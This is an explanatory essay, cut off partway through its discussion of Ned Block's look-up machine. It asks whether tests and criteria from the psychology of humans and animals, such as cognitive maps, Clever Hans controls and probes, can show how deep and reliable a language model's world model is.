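# Can the study of human and animal minds tell us how good a language model's world model is?

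## What a world model is, and what counts as evidence of one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these systems about geography, falling objects and the motives of their colleagues, and the answers are often right. Researchers disagree about how the models produce them. Some think the network has formed a *world model*, an internal representation of the places, things and people that its training text describes. Others think it has stored many word patterns and rules of thumb that yield right answers but don't form a model of anything. Psychologists faced much the same question about people and rats decades earlier. Whether their tests also work for language models depends on what a world model is and what would count as evidence of one.

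The way language models learn does not settle whether they have world models. Engineers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the network's numerical weights slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. After many rounds, developers usually train the network further on example dialogues and human ratings. Next-token prediction is scored only on tokens, not on facts about things like cities or gravity. A network could reduce its errors by tracking the situation a text describes, by learning which phrases tend to occur together, or by some mixture of the two.

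Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that text is a projection of the world, so a network that predicts text well is learning a compressed representation of the world. The computer scientists Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun attribute language models' success largely to approximate retrieval from memorised text. Melanie Mitchell reports both views in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, along with a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense.

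One argument for Sutskever's view is that a network has too few weights to memorise all its training text, so it has to compress. A few variables that capture how some part of the world works would help it both compress the text and predict it. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, took this argument seriously but cautioned that text can be compressed in many ways, most of which recover nothing about physics or people. Their example is machine translation, where a system might get far using only regularities between languages. They called the step from word prediction to world models "a leap of faith", though they thought some early experiments made it look realistic.

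### From small-scale models to language models

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik described the idea of a world model in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He asked how a person can tell that a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge and sending a train over it. He answered that the person translates the external situation into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge. Craik pointed out that machines already did this. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls as the tide does at a given port. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but Craik said it has a "similar relation-structure" to the tide. He proposed that nervous systems work on the same principle, and that an animal with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can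 try out alternatives there and avoid danger before it arrives.

The American psychologist Edward Tolman developed a related idea from experiments on rats. In 1946 he and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and offered a fan of new ones, a design known as the sunburst maze. Many rats took a path that led roughly towards the food. Tolman's group concluded that the animals had learned to expect food at a place, whereas the rival stimulus-response theory held that they had learned a chain of turns. The phrase "cognitive map" came two years later, in Tolman's 1948 paper. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* criticises textbooks because they tend to leave out the later, messier results. By 1996 one researcher wanted to retire the concept, and another wanted to drop the assumption that mammals form such maps at all. Delmore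 (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, also argues that readers distort the 1948 paper when they treat it as an early manifesto for internal representations. People now propose to apply the cognitive map standard to language models, although it was never settled that rats meet it.

Psychologists developed the idea into a theory of human reasoning, in which people build a mental model whose structure corresponds to that of the situation and draw conclusions from it. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to that theory, credits Craik with the idea of small-scale models but notes that he thought human reasoning used verbal rules. Research on intuitive physics applies the same idea to objects. People can see at a glance that a stack of plates is about to topple, and an influential account holds that they do this by running a rough internal simulation, similar to the physics engine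 in a video game. The simulation needs only as much detail as the task requires, so a coarse one is enough to predict whether spilt water will run left or right.

AI researchers were building world models by the late 1960s, when a program called SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a table from a hand-built model of the blocks. Such models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that the world is its own best model. Neural networks revived the idea because a network might form a model that nobody had written by hand. Researchers still dispute whether networks do this. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* said in 2025 that language models mostly acquire "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that don't form a coherent whole.

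### A map that preserves structure

Mitchell lists several definitions of "world model" that differ over whether the model must capture causes and whether it must support action. Most share Craik's central idea that a world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world, and that the system uses to predict, reason or act.

"Preserves the structure" has an exact meaning. Let *s* be a state of the world and *a* an action. Let *T* be the world's transition, so that *T(s,a)* is the state that follows when someone does *a* in *s*. Let *h* be the map that takes each state of the world to an internal state, and let *t* be the model's own transition from one internal state to the next. Then *h* preserves structure if, for every state and action,

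*h(T(s,a)) = t(h(s),a)*

When an action changes the world from one state to another, a model that starts in the internal state standing for the first and simulates the action must end in the internal state standing for the second. Mathematicians call a map from world states to internal states that meets this condition a homomorphism.

For example, a house might have three rooms in a row, with the kitchen on the left, the hall in the middle and the bedroom on the right. The only actions are to go left and to go right, and anyone who walks into an outer wall stays put. The model represents each room by a number, with *h* mapping the kitchen to 1, the hall to 2 and the bedroom to 3. The model's transition adds one for "right" but never goes above 3, and subtracts one for "left" but never goes below 1. With three rooms and two actions, there are six cases to check.

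| Start and action | Where the person ends up | *h(T(s,a))* | *t(h(s),a)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, left | Kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen, right | Hall | 2 | 2 |
| Hall, left | Kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Hall, right | Bedroom | 3 | 3 |
| Bedroom, left | Hall | 2 | 2 |
| Bedroom, right | Bedroom | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns agree in every case, so the numbers model the house, even though they have no walls or doors. If we change one rule so that "right" from 3 leads to 1, as if the house were a ring, five of the six cases still hold. Someone who tested the model only on trips that never run into the bedroom's outer wall would miss the error.

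A world model can leave out details that make no difference to where a step leads, such as the colour of the curtains. But it cannot merge the hall and the bedroom into one internal state, because "left" leads from the hall to the kitchen and from the bedroom to the hall, and no single rule for the merged state gives both results.

A model can also satisfy the formula without being able to tell the kitchen from the bedroom. If it maps all three rooms to the same internal state, and every action leaves that state unchanged, all six equations hold. Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, trained networks to satisfy a version of this equation, along with a condition on rewards, and warned that training can collapse into this trivial solution. To prevent that, they added a term to the training objective that pushes the representations of different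 states apart. They wanted the equation to hold because, if it and the condition on rewards are both satisfied, the best plan inside the model is also a best plan in the world.

### Depth, reliability and the trouble with scores

World models differ in *depth*, the amount of the world's structure (its entities, relations and causes) that they capture. Deeper models can support more what-if questions. Mitchell describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that starts with a look-up table of stored answers, moves through a map of the solar system and an orrery with moving planets, and ends with a simulator that computes gravity. The map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. The orrery also shows where the planets will be next month. Only the simulator can calculate what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

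A separate property, *reliability*, is how consistently a system uses its world model and gets the right result, including in unfamiliar conditions. Kelvin's tide predictor was reliable but shallow. It gave good tide tables, but nobody could have used it to find out what the tides would do if the Moon were twice as far away. A student who understands Newton's laws but misapplies them half the time is unreliable despite having a deep world model.

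In 2023 Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it gave the opposite answer, the cube on the sphere, eight times out of ten. GPT-4 may have had no model of balance and relied on how often certain phrases occur together, which would be a lack of depth. Or it may have had a model of balance but failed to use it when the wording was rarer, which would be a lack of reliability. We can't tell which from the answers alone.

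Cognitive scientists describe this gap with the terms *performance* and *competence*. Performance is what a system is observed to do, such as its score on a test, and competence is the underlying general ability that the test is meant to measure. Performance can fall short of competence when a question is badly worded, but it can also exceed competence. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. A tester who had tried only lists of 30 letters would have concluded that GPT-4 could count. Newer models can do this task, but test scores can still overstate competence.

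### Three levels at which two systems can match

Arguments about language models are often about whether they do something "the same way" as people, a phrase too vague to argue about. Ku and colleagues make it more precise using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for explaining any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations the system uses and the steps it takes with them. The implementation level concerns the hardware, such as neurons, transistors or gears.

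Addition shows how two systems can match at one level and differ at another. A shop till and a child with a pencil both compute sums. If both add the last digits first and carry, they share an algorithm and differ only in hardware. A second child who has memorized a table of sums gives the same answers as the first for any sum in the table, but uses a different algorithm on the same kind of hardware.

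In debates about language models, *mechanism* mostly means the algorithmic level: the representations and processes that produce the behaviour. Saying that a language model has the same mechanism as a person is therefore a strong claim, and matching answers are not enough to establish it. An explanation can also be right at one level and wrong at another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that rule-based accounts of human thought may describe the problem the mind solves but not how the mind solves it. Ku and colleagues warn that procedure and hardware are hard to separate in neural networks, because what a network has learned is spread over its weights, with no separate program to inspect.

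### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Evidence about a language model's world model comes from its answers, from what researchers can read in its internal activity, and from what happens when they change that activity.

Behavioural evidence is the easiest to get, and it is often the only kind available to outsiders when a company keeps a model's weights private. It shows where a system succeeds and fails, but success alone doesn't show how the system does the task. Mitchell recalls an image classifier that seemed to recognise malignant skin lesions but had learned to look for rulers, because malignant lesions in the training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. A *control experiment* can test for such a shortcut with cases where the rival explanation predicts a different result, in this case photographs of harmless lesions with rulers. More searching behavioural tests start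 from a specific hypothesis about the world's states. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes one in which researchers give a trained model small new tasks whose answers depend only on the hypothesised state, then examine how it extends them to further cases.

Some researchers think we should look for a world model inside a system, not in its behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model by what is inside. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses perfectly from a stored list of move sequences, yet it would be odd to credit it with a model of the game.

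Their definition builds on the *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Suppose a network reads stories about someone walking through the three-room house. Researchers record its activity at the end of each story, label each recording with the room the person is in, and train the probe on some of the recordings. Then they check whether it names the right room on the rest. In symbols, let *w* be the state of the world, α the process that turns it into text, *f₁* the part of the network up to the point of recording, and *g* the probe. The network contains a model of the feature φ if

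*φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))*

at least to a good approximation. The probe has to be simple, usually a linear function, since a powerful one could work out the room for itself from whatever traces of the text survive in the activity.

Even a simple probe can make a network seem to have worked out more than it has. Li and colleagues therefore require that no equally simple function could read the feature straight from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other, for example, already contain rough geographic information that a linear function can read, so finding geography inside a language model does not show that the network worked it out. Li and colleagues also want to exclude features that the output already reveals. If someone trains a network to label reviews as happy or angry, finding that its activity distinguishes the two tells us nothing new.

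A probe that passes these tests shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not that the network uses it. The network might encode the room in one part of its activity and draw its answer from another part. The equation also covers only half of the earlier formula. It describes *h*, the map from the world to internal states, but Li and colleagues deliberately leave out *t*, the step from one state to the next. A network could therefore encode that the person is in the hall but be unable to work out what lies to the right.

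Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation with an *intervention*, which is a deliberate change to the network's internal activity, made to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its developers found a single neuron whose activity tracked how positive a review was. Holding that neuron at one while the network generated text made the text favourable, and holding it at zero made the text negative. This is much better evidence that the network uses the representation than a correlation would be. Neuroscientists run similar tests when they switch on an animal's neurons with light. The most discussed case in language modelling is a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, where changing the network's internal representation of the board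 changed the moves it predicted.

Interventions also have limits. The neuron controlled the tone of the review, but the rest of the network determined most of the choice of characters. An effect found on stories about one small domain may be absent elsewhere, and Li and colleagues suspect that such local world models are the most one can hope for in a general-purpose system. A failed intervention is hard to interpret, because the network may keep copies of the same information in several layers. A successful one doesn't rule out that the network also uses crude shortcuts, which follow-up work found in the Othello network. Interventions can show that a world model helps produce an answer, but finding out how reliably it prevails over the shortcuts requires going back to behaviour.

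### When the better scorer has the poorer model

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment that shows why the choice between these kinds of evidence matters. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of measured distances. EQUATION computes *d = ½gt²*, where *d* is the distance, *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. LOOK-UP scores higher because its entries come from real falls, which include air resistance, while the formula ignores it.

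By the standard of depth, EQUATION has the better model of falling objects, because only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time and gravity. For a time missing from the table, such as 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres. EQUATION can also be adapted to the Moon by putting a smaller *g* into the formula, whereas the table has nothing to adjust. EQUATION's lower score comes from an idealisation that any physics student would recognise.

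Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all these facts and still disagree about the verdict. One thinks benchmark performance is at least part of understanding, so LOOK-UP is ahead. The other thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, which consists in having the right internal structure. Similarly, a high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but holding the thermometer over a candle raises the reading without making anyone ill. If a benchmark score is only evidence, it can mislead in the same way, most easily when developers have tuned a system to the test.

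The scientists hold different accounts of understanding. *Model-based* accounts define it by a system's representations and procedures, and *ability-based* accounts by what the system can do. If the ability that matters is getting new cases right, EQUATION understands better than LOOK-UP on an ability-based account too, and most people who build benchmarks do want to generalise beyond the questions on the page. The difficulty for ability-based accounts is deciding how far to generalise. Success with falls in a vacuum might show an understanding of falling objects, or only of falls in a vacuum. The difficulty for model-based accounts is that an internal structure that never affects behaviour hardly seems to amount to understanding. Some philosophers also require that a system acquired its abilities in a certain way, or that it has experience, but neither requirement bears much on whether its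 world model is deep or reliable.

The definition of a world model given earlier takes something from each side, since it requires both that the structure is there and that the system uses it. High scores are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for having a world model. LOOK-UP resembles a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which seems intelligent because it looks up its replies. Most people can easily say what such a machine lacks when they can see the table. Nobody can simply look inside a language model and see whether it has a world model, so the dispute is over what to infer from tests. Yildirim and Paul are among the researchers who would take the standard from cognitive science and test language models for the kinds of world model that people seem to use, such as intuitive physics and cognitive maps. Some critics reply that a language model can match human performance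 by a different mechanism, so a score that is good evidence of a world model in a person may not be good evidence of one in a machine. Others think the human mind is the wrong standard, because a network could have a deep and reliable world model that is nothing like a person's and that tests made for people would miss.

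## The case for judging language models by standards from the study of minds

The case for holding language models to the standards of natural minds starts from how well people and animals cope with the unfamiliar:

1. People and many other animals handle situations they have never met before, after fairly little experience.
2. They can do this because they have world models of entities, relations and causes, and can reuse the same model for many purposes.
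3. The benefit comes from the match between model and world, whatever the system is made of. A system with such a model should therefore generalise too, and a system without one should go wrong once a situation stops resembling its training.
4. Experiments can show whether a system has such a model, even when the experimenters cannot rely on what it says about itself.

If all four premises hold, tests from cognitive science should forecast where a language model will fail.

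Few people dispute the first premise. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty, 2024) contrasts people, who learn language through interaction and several senses, with language models, which take in far more text. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compares children with AI models at discovering new tools and causal structures, and concludes that machines may need more than large amounts of text and images to innovate as children do. The models tested are now old, but the point about children still holds. The second premise is less secure, as the long argument over Tolman's rats shows, though internal simulation remains an influential explanation of how people judge whether things will fall or spill.

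The argument depends most on the third premise, which extends it from natural minds to machines. Half of that premise has mathematical support. If a model meets the homomorphism condition for every state and action, and starts in the right internal state, then simulating a series of actions inside it gives the right outcome, even from a place the system has never visited. But to forecast failure we also need the other half, that a system without a world model will go wrong. Evidence about people can't establish that, since it shows only one way of generalising. A system might also do well by storing so much that few questions are new to it. The LOOK-UP table had no entry for a fall of 2.5 seconds, but a bigger table would have had fewer gaps.

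### As much world model as frequent tasks reward

Yildirim and Paul's theory of where a language model's gaps will be starts from a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. In the March 2024 version of their article, they define one kind, *instrumental knowledge*, as knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument. Text on the internet is full of tasks that nobody set for a machine. For example, a long post may end with "TL;DR" and a one-line summary, and a network will predict that line better if it recognises that the task is now to summarise. The same goes for translations and for questions followed by answers. By learning to predict such text, a network learns to recognise and carry out many tasks.

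*Worldly knowledge* is the more ordinary kind. By Yildirim and Paul's definition, someone has worldly knowledge of a fact about objects, places or people only if they use their world model to grasp it. A person can know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball by imagining how the objects would move. A language model might state the same fact using instrumental knowledge alone.

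In 2023, GPT-4 was right about the ball and the box but mostly wrong about the sphere and the cube, which shows how a model might answer correctly without relying on a world model. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible two phrases were, based on which words tend to occur together. That method would work for common phrases but become less accurate as phrases got rarer.

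This illustrates the theory well but is weak evidence for it, because twenty answers to one pair of questions could have other explanations. A stronger test would include the mixed pairs (a ball on a cube, a sphere on a box) and objects that people seldom write about, and would check whether accuracy falls as the phrases get rarer. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and we can't tell from its mistake whether current models would make it.

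Yildirim and Paul mainly argue that we should expect a language model to acquire roughly as much of a world model as is useful for the frequent tasks in its training. Detailed world models take a lot of computation. In their view, simulating how objects collide, or planning how to handle them, may involve computations as complex as those of the language model itself. Next-token training rewards a network for that computation only insofar as its predictions improve, and a coarse model is good enough for most predictions. Yildirim and Paul call this tradeoff *resource-rational*, a term for making the best use of limited computing power.

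People also simplify. Yildirim and Paul cite work by Ho and colleagues (2022) on how people plan a route through a maze. According to that work, people plan with a simplified maze that leaves out many of the walls, and their plan is still about as good. But people can adjust the level of detail to their current goal, whereas a language model's level of detail is set implicitly during training, where developers can't easily see or control it.

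The theory predicts more errors on questions that need a fine-grained simulation and on questions unlike those common in training. A language model might correctly answer that spilt water will run to the left, but get its exact path wrong. Yildirim and Paul ask for benchmarks that vary both the detail a question needs and how common such cases are in the training text. If errors didn't increase with detail or rarity, that would count against the theory.

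In 2023 there was little evidence that networks trained on ordinary text had world models. The Othello network was encouraging, but Yildirim and Paul point out that it had more than a million training examples from a small world in which every square had its own token. Ordinary text covers most of the world more thinly and doesn't label its parts so neatly. They also cite Abdou and colleagues, who compared how a language model's internal activity arranges colour words with how similar the colours look to people, and found a correlation of only about 0.2. Yildirim and Paul found this telling because the space of colours has just three dimensions and people presumably write about colour a lot. They expected larger models to do better, but thought it plausible that a language model's worldly knowledge would stay partial in most realistic settings.

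### The objection that a tool knows nothing

In *LLMs don't know anything*, a 2024 letter to the journal that published the article, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the whole project. Nobody thinks that a map knows the way home or that an abacus is good at sums. These are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. According to the letter, language models are tools too. They perform our tasks and have none of their own, and their answers are true or relevant only by our standards.

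Goddu and colleagues also object to the word "instrumental". In psychology, instrumental learning is an animal's discovery that its own actions have effects, for instance that pressing a lever brings food. They argue that no amount of prediction can give a system this kind of learning. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall repeating in the order green, yellow, red can predict that green comes after red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would change it. They think people develop a concept of cause from their own and others' goal-directed actions, and that a next-token predictor has no such experience.

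Yildirim and Paul admitted to one leap of faith, but Goddu and colleagues count three: that a model of something could become the thing it models, that detecting statistical patterns could yield causal knowledge, and that a language model is an agent, something that can do or know things.

On the point about causes, Yildirim and Paul speculated in the original article that compressing text could recover the process that produced it, but did not claim that prediction guarantees a causal model. They offered the Othello network, which learned only from lists of moves, as a case where this recovery had happened.

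The traffic light is also an unusually poor source of information. Someone watching the wall sees no actions, whereas a list of Othello moves records actions, and ordinary text is full of reports of what people did and what happened as a result. Whether a network can learn about causes from second-hand reports is an empirical question, and the letter's evidence doesn't settle it because it concerns how children come to understand causes.

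The two sides are arguing about different things when they discuss agency. Even if Goddu and colleagues are right that only living beings know anything, a map can still show the layout of a town well or badly, and a walker has good reason to check it before setting out. Like a map's accuracy, depth and reliability don't require knowledge, so a language model can have them. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to avoid the word "knowledge" than to reject the tests.

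Hussain, Mata and Wulff complain in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that critics dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors without saying what capacity the models lack. That is only partly fair to Goddu and colleagues, who say the models lack a grasp of what it is to make something happen. Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes like this one in *The Philosophy of Language Models* to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which better tests are unlikely to settle.

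### Ants that keep track of their position

Animals have world models too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's mid-2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* borrows an example from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, in which an ant wanders about and then heads straight back to its nest. The ant does this by *dead reckoning*, which means keeping a running record of its position from the direction and length of each stretch it walks. If the ant goes 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, the record changes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4). By Pythagoras, the nest is now 5 metres away, in the direction (−3, −4). Each update to the record mirrors a movement in the world, as the homomorphism condition requires. An ant that had only memorised its steps would have to retrace all 7 metres.

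The ant's model is shallow, but if we know what it contains, we can predict where the ant will go wrong. If someone picked the ant up and put it down 2 metres further south, dead reckoning alone would take it to a spot 2 metres south of the nest, because being carried does not change the record. Cognitive scientists hope to make this sort of prediction about language models. The ant also lends some support to the third premise, since its nervous system is tiny and very unlike ours, yet it still benefits from a model that matches the world.

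Marcus defines a world model as a lasting, stable internal representation of a set of entities, which the system can update as things change. He argues that language models have nothing of the kind and are in some ways "no match for an ant". His main example is chess. There are only 20 possible positions after White's first move, and the standard openings appear often in the training text, so a language model can get through the early moves by imitation. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and the models he describes begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it tried to make that move in a game with one of his readers. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher forced an illegal move from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, after four moves in one game and six in another.

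A system that states a rule correctly and then breaks it is unreliable. But the models of 2025 may still have represented the board internally, since a system can lose track of a representation or fail to use it. Marcus goes further and says that language models never form a proper world model of anything, which no number of failures could show. He accepts the Othello network as solid evidence against his view, but says it is the only such evidence he has seen.

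He also asks for more than Yildirim and Paul, who accept a coarse model if the task allows it. He wants representations of particular entities and their properties, like those in a physics engine, and doubts that a function predicting the next state from the current state and an action would be enough for general intelligence. So people who agree that language models should meet the standard of natural minds can still disagree about what that standard is.

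### Criteria and methods

Marcus, Yildirim and Paul all borrow *criteria*, or views about what a good world model looks like, from the study of minds. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind do too. To measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, they propose a framework that describes what AI systems can do in relation to human cognitive abilities.

Researchers can also borrow the methods psychologists have developed for testing infants and animals, who can't explain what they are doing. These methods can help with language models too, because a model's explanations can be fluent but unreliable. For example, ChatGPT's description of how a queen moves did not predict how it would move one.

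Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, recommends drawing on the cognitive sciences because their researchers have long assessed general intelligence in different species. He argues that we evaluate a system mainly to predict how it will perform in use, and that the usual scores predict this badly. Suppose a developer tests a maze-solving program on a hundred mazes and reports that it solved 80. That number depends on which mazes the developer picked, and adding easy ones would raise it. If the developer instead reports the largest maze the program can reliably solve, adding easy mazes doesn't change the result, and a buyer with a bigger maze can expect the program to be unreliable on it.

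The maze example is simple because anyone can see how big a maze is. Abilities such as language understanding are hidden, so testers have to infer them from performance. Psychologists say that a test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the general ability it is named after, and *predictive validity* to the degree that its scores predict behaviour outside the test. A test that is valid in both ways for people may not be valid for a new kind of subject. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog would score zero, partly because it can't read or write, but that wouldn't show that dogs have no intelligence. The same kind of test can overestimate a language model, because the model reads and writes very well and may have seen the questions before.

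### Clever Hans and the climbing circle

Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles for testing AI systems, drawn from research on infants and animals. The essay is based on her keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and she published the principles in *AI Magazine* in 2026. She thinks AI researchers rely too much on benchmark accuracy. A model may score well because it saw the questions in training, pieced together answers from similar ones, or found a shortcut, and testers rarely check whether it gives the same answer twice.

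Her first principle is to watch for our habit of seeing human traits everywhere. For example, a monkey that seems to be smiling happily is in fact terrified. Her second, perhaps the most important in her view, is to be sceptical of every hypothesis, including one's own, and to design control experiments that test for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour. Her example is Clever Hans, a German horse famous in 1904 as "the first thinking animal". Hans tapped a hoof to answer questions about arithmetic, the time, playing cards and the composers of musical pieces. People first suspected that the trainer was signalling the answers, but Hans could perform with the trainer away. An official study that year concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine.

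The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907, by testing Hans in conditions where thinking and reading faces would lead to different results.

| | Trainer absent | Questioner doesn't know the answer | Hans can't see the questioner's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if Hans works out the answers | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Expected if Hans reads the questioner's face | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
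| What happened | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

Removing the trainer had ruled out a hoax but could not distinguish these two explanations, because Hans would succeed under either. Pfungst concluded that Hans stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. The questioners made these changes unknowingly, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried. Testing Hans on harder sums would not have helped, because a questioner who knew the answer would have given the same signs. For the same reason, Mitchell would like to see more rigorous tests of AI rather than ever harder benchmarks.

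Pfungst's explanation held up, but controls do not always settle a question so clearly. In 2007 J. K. Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a puppet play in which a wooden circle with googly eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed the circle up, and in the other a square pushed it down. Given a choice between the two shapes, nearly all the infants reached for the helpful triangle. The researchers ran controls for simpler preferences, such as liking upward movement, and concluded that infants as young as six months prefer those who help others.

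In 2012 a group led by D. Scarf noticed that the circle had bounced briefly when it reached the top but had not bounced in the other scene. They ran the play again with the bounce at the top, at the bottom or in both places. The infants tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, and when both scenes had one, they split evenly. In 2015 Hamlin replied that small differences in the new scenes might have kept the infants from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024 researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

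The 2007 study would have counted as careful work in AI evaluation. It had a clear hypothesis and several controls, but a control can only exclude an explanation that somebody has thought of, and at first nobody had thought of the bounce. The dispute lasted 17 years, far longer than most language models stay in use. But a researcher can put thousands of questions to a language model in an afternoon and start afresh each time, which no one can do with infants. The delay in AI may have more to do with the field's habits than with how fast researchers can run tests. Mitchell complains that reviewers at AI conferences often look down on replications and extensions of earlier work as "incremental".

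Her other principles are about learning more from each test. Researchers should vary the questions to see whether success carries over, as she and Martha Lewis did when they gave GPT models letter puzzles with a made-up alphabet. They should also investigate how a system produces its answers, even when they can study only its behaviour. Many young children can count aloud before they understand numbers as quantities, and psychologists have used experiments to work out how that understanding develops. In ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles, Mitchell and her colleagues asked AI models to state the rule they had applied, because a model can get a grid right by using an unintended rule.

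She also asks testers to separate performance from competence. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants under about nine months don't realise that a hidden toy still exists, because they don't search for it. Many later psychologists think the infants do realise it, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. Similarly, Hu and Frank (2024) found that small language models did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical, even though the probabilities they assigned to sentences showed a grasp of grammar.

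Finally, researchers should study errors and publish negative results. In work that Mitchell cites, GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct output was a rare piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. Its trouble with lists of 29 letters fits this pattern. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden the pattern, which is close to the one Yildirim and Paul's theory predicts.

### Using the methods without the criteria

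A researcher can use these methods without believing that a good world model has to resemble ours. Pfungst didn't have to assume that horses think as people do, and he showed that the one he studied was doing something quite different. Cuskley and colleagues use a framework of four questions from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, to argue that language models resemble people only superficially. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, reports on an article in *Science* that proposes rethinking how we evaluate AI and no longer asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human.

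To test whether an ability is robust, an experimenter still has to decide which changes to a question should make no difference. Mitchell's essay describes these as changes that would not affect humans' answers, which makes human performance the standard again. That standard isn't always the right one. Most people are slower and less accurate at sums in Roman numerals, but a calculator wouldn't be worse for handling them perfectly.

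The standard can often come from the world rather than from people's answers. A cube on a sphere is as hard to balance as a box on a ball, so a system that has a model of balance, and uses it, should give the same answer for both, whether or not people do. This works for physics, maps and board games, where the facts are clear, but it is harder for letter puzzles and other analogies, where the right answer depends partly on what people find natural.

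Giving up criteria for what goes on inside the system is a greater loss, because control experiments only show what happens in conditions that somebody has tried. Predicting what will happen in other conditions requires a theory of what the system is doing, and the third premise was supposed to provide one from what we know about natural minds. Pfungst had a theory of how Hans the horse answered questions, so he could predict that Hans would fail with any questioner who didn't know the answer. He got that theory by watching Hans and the people around him, and he couldn't have got it from an account of how humans do arithmetic.

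## The objection that the same performance can come from a different mechanism

The horse Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions correctly by watching people's faces rather than by calculating. Critics of borrowing tests from psychology suspect that language models also give correct answers without using the ability being tested.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of false-belief tests. In a typical one, a child hears that Sally put a marble in a basket and left the room, and that someone then moved the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. In 2023 Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did about as well on such stories as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then changed small details, in ways that still called for reasoning about false beliefs, and performance dropped significantly. Millière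 and Buckner think that even a pass on the altered stories would have to be interpreted cautiously. We trust these tests with children because we have independent reasons to think that children reason about other minds, whereas a language model might get the same answers by interpolating between patterns in its training text.

### Block's look-up machine

The best-known example of this objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagined programmers writing down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one side makes sense throughout. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

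An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that start with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that start with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It has a sensible reply to everything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all its jokes and insights came from the programmers.

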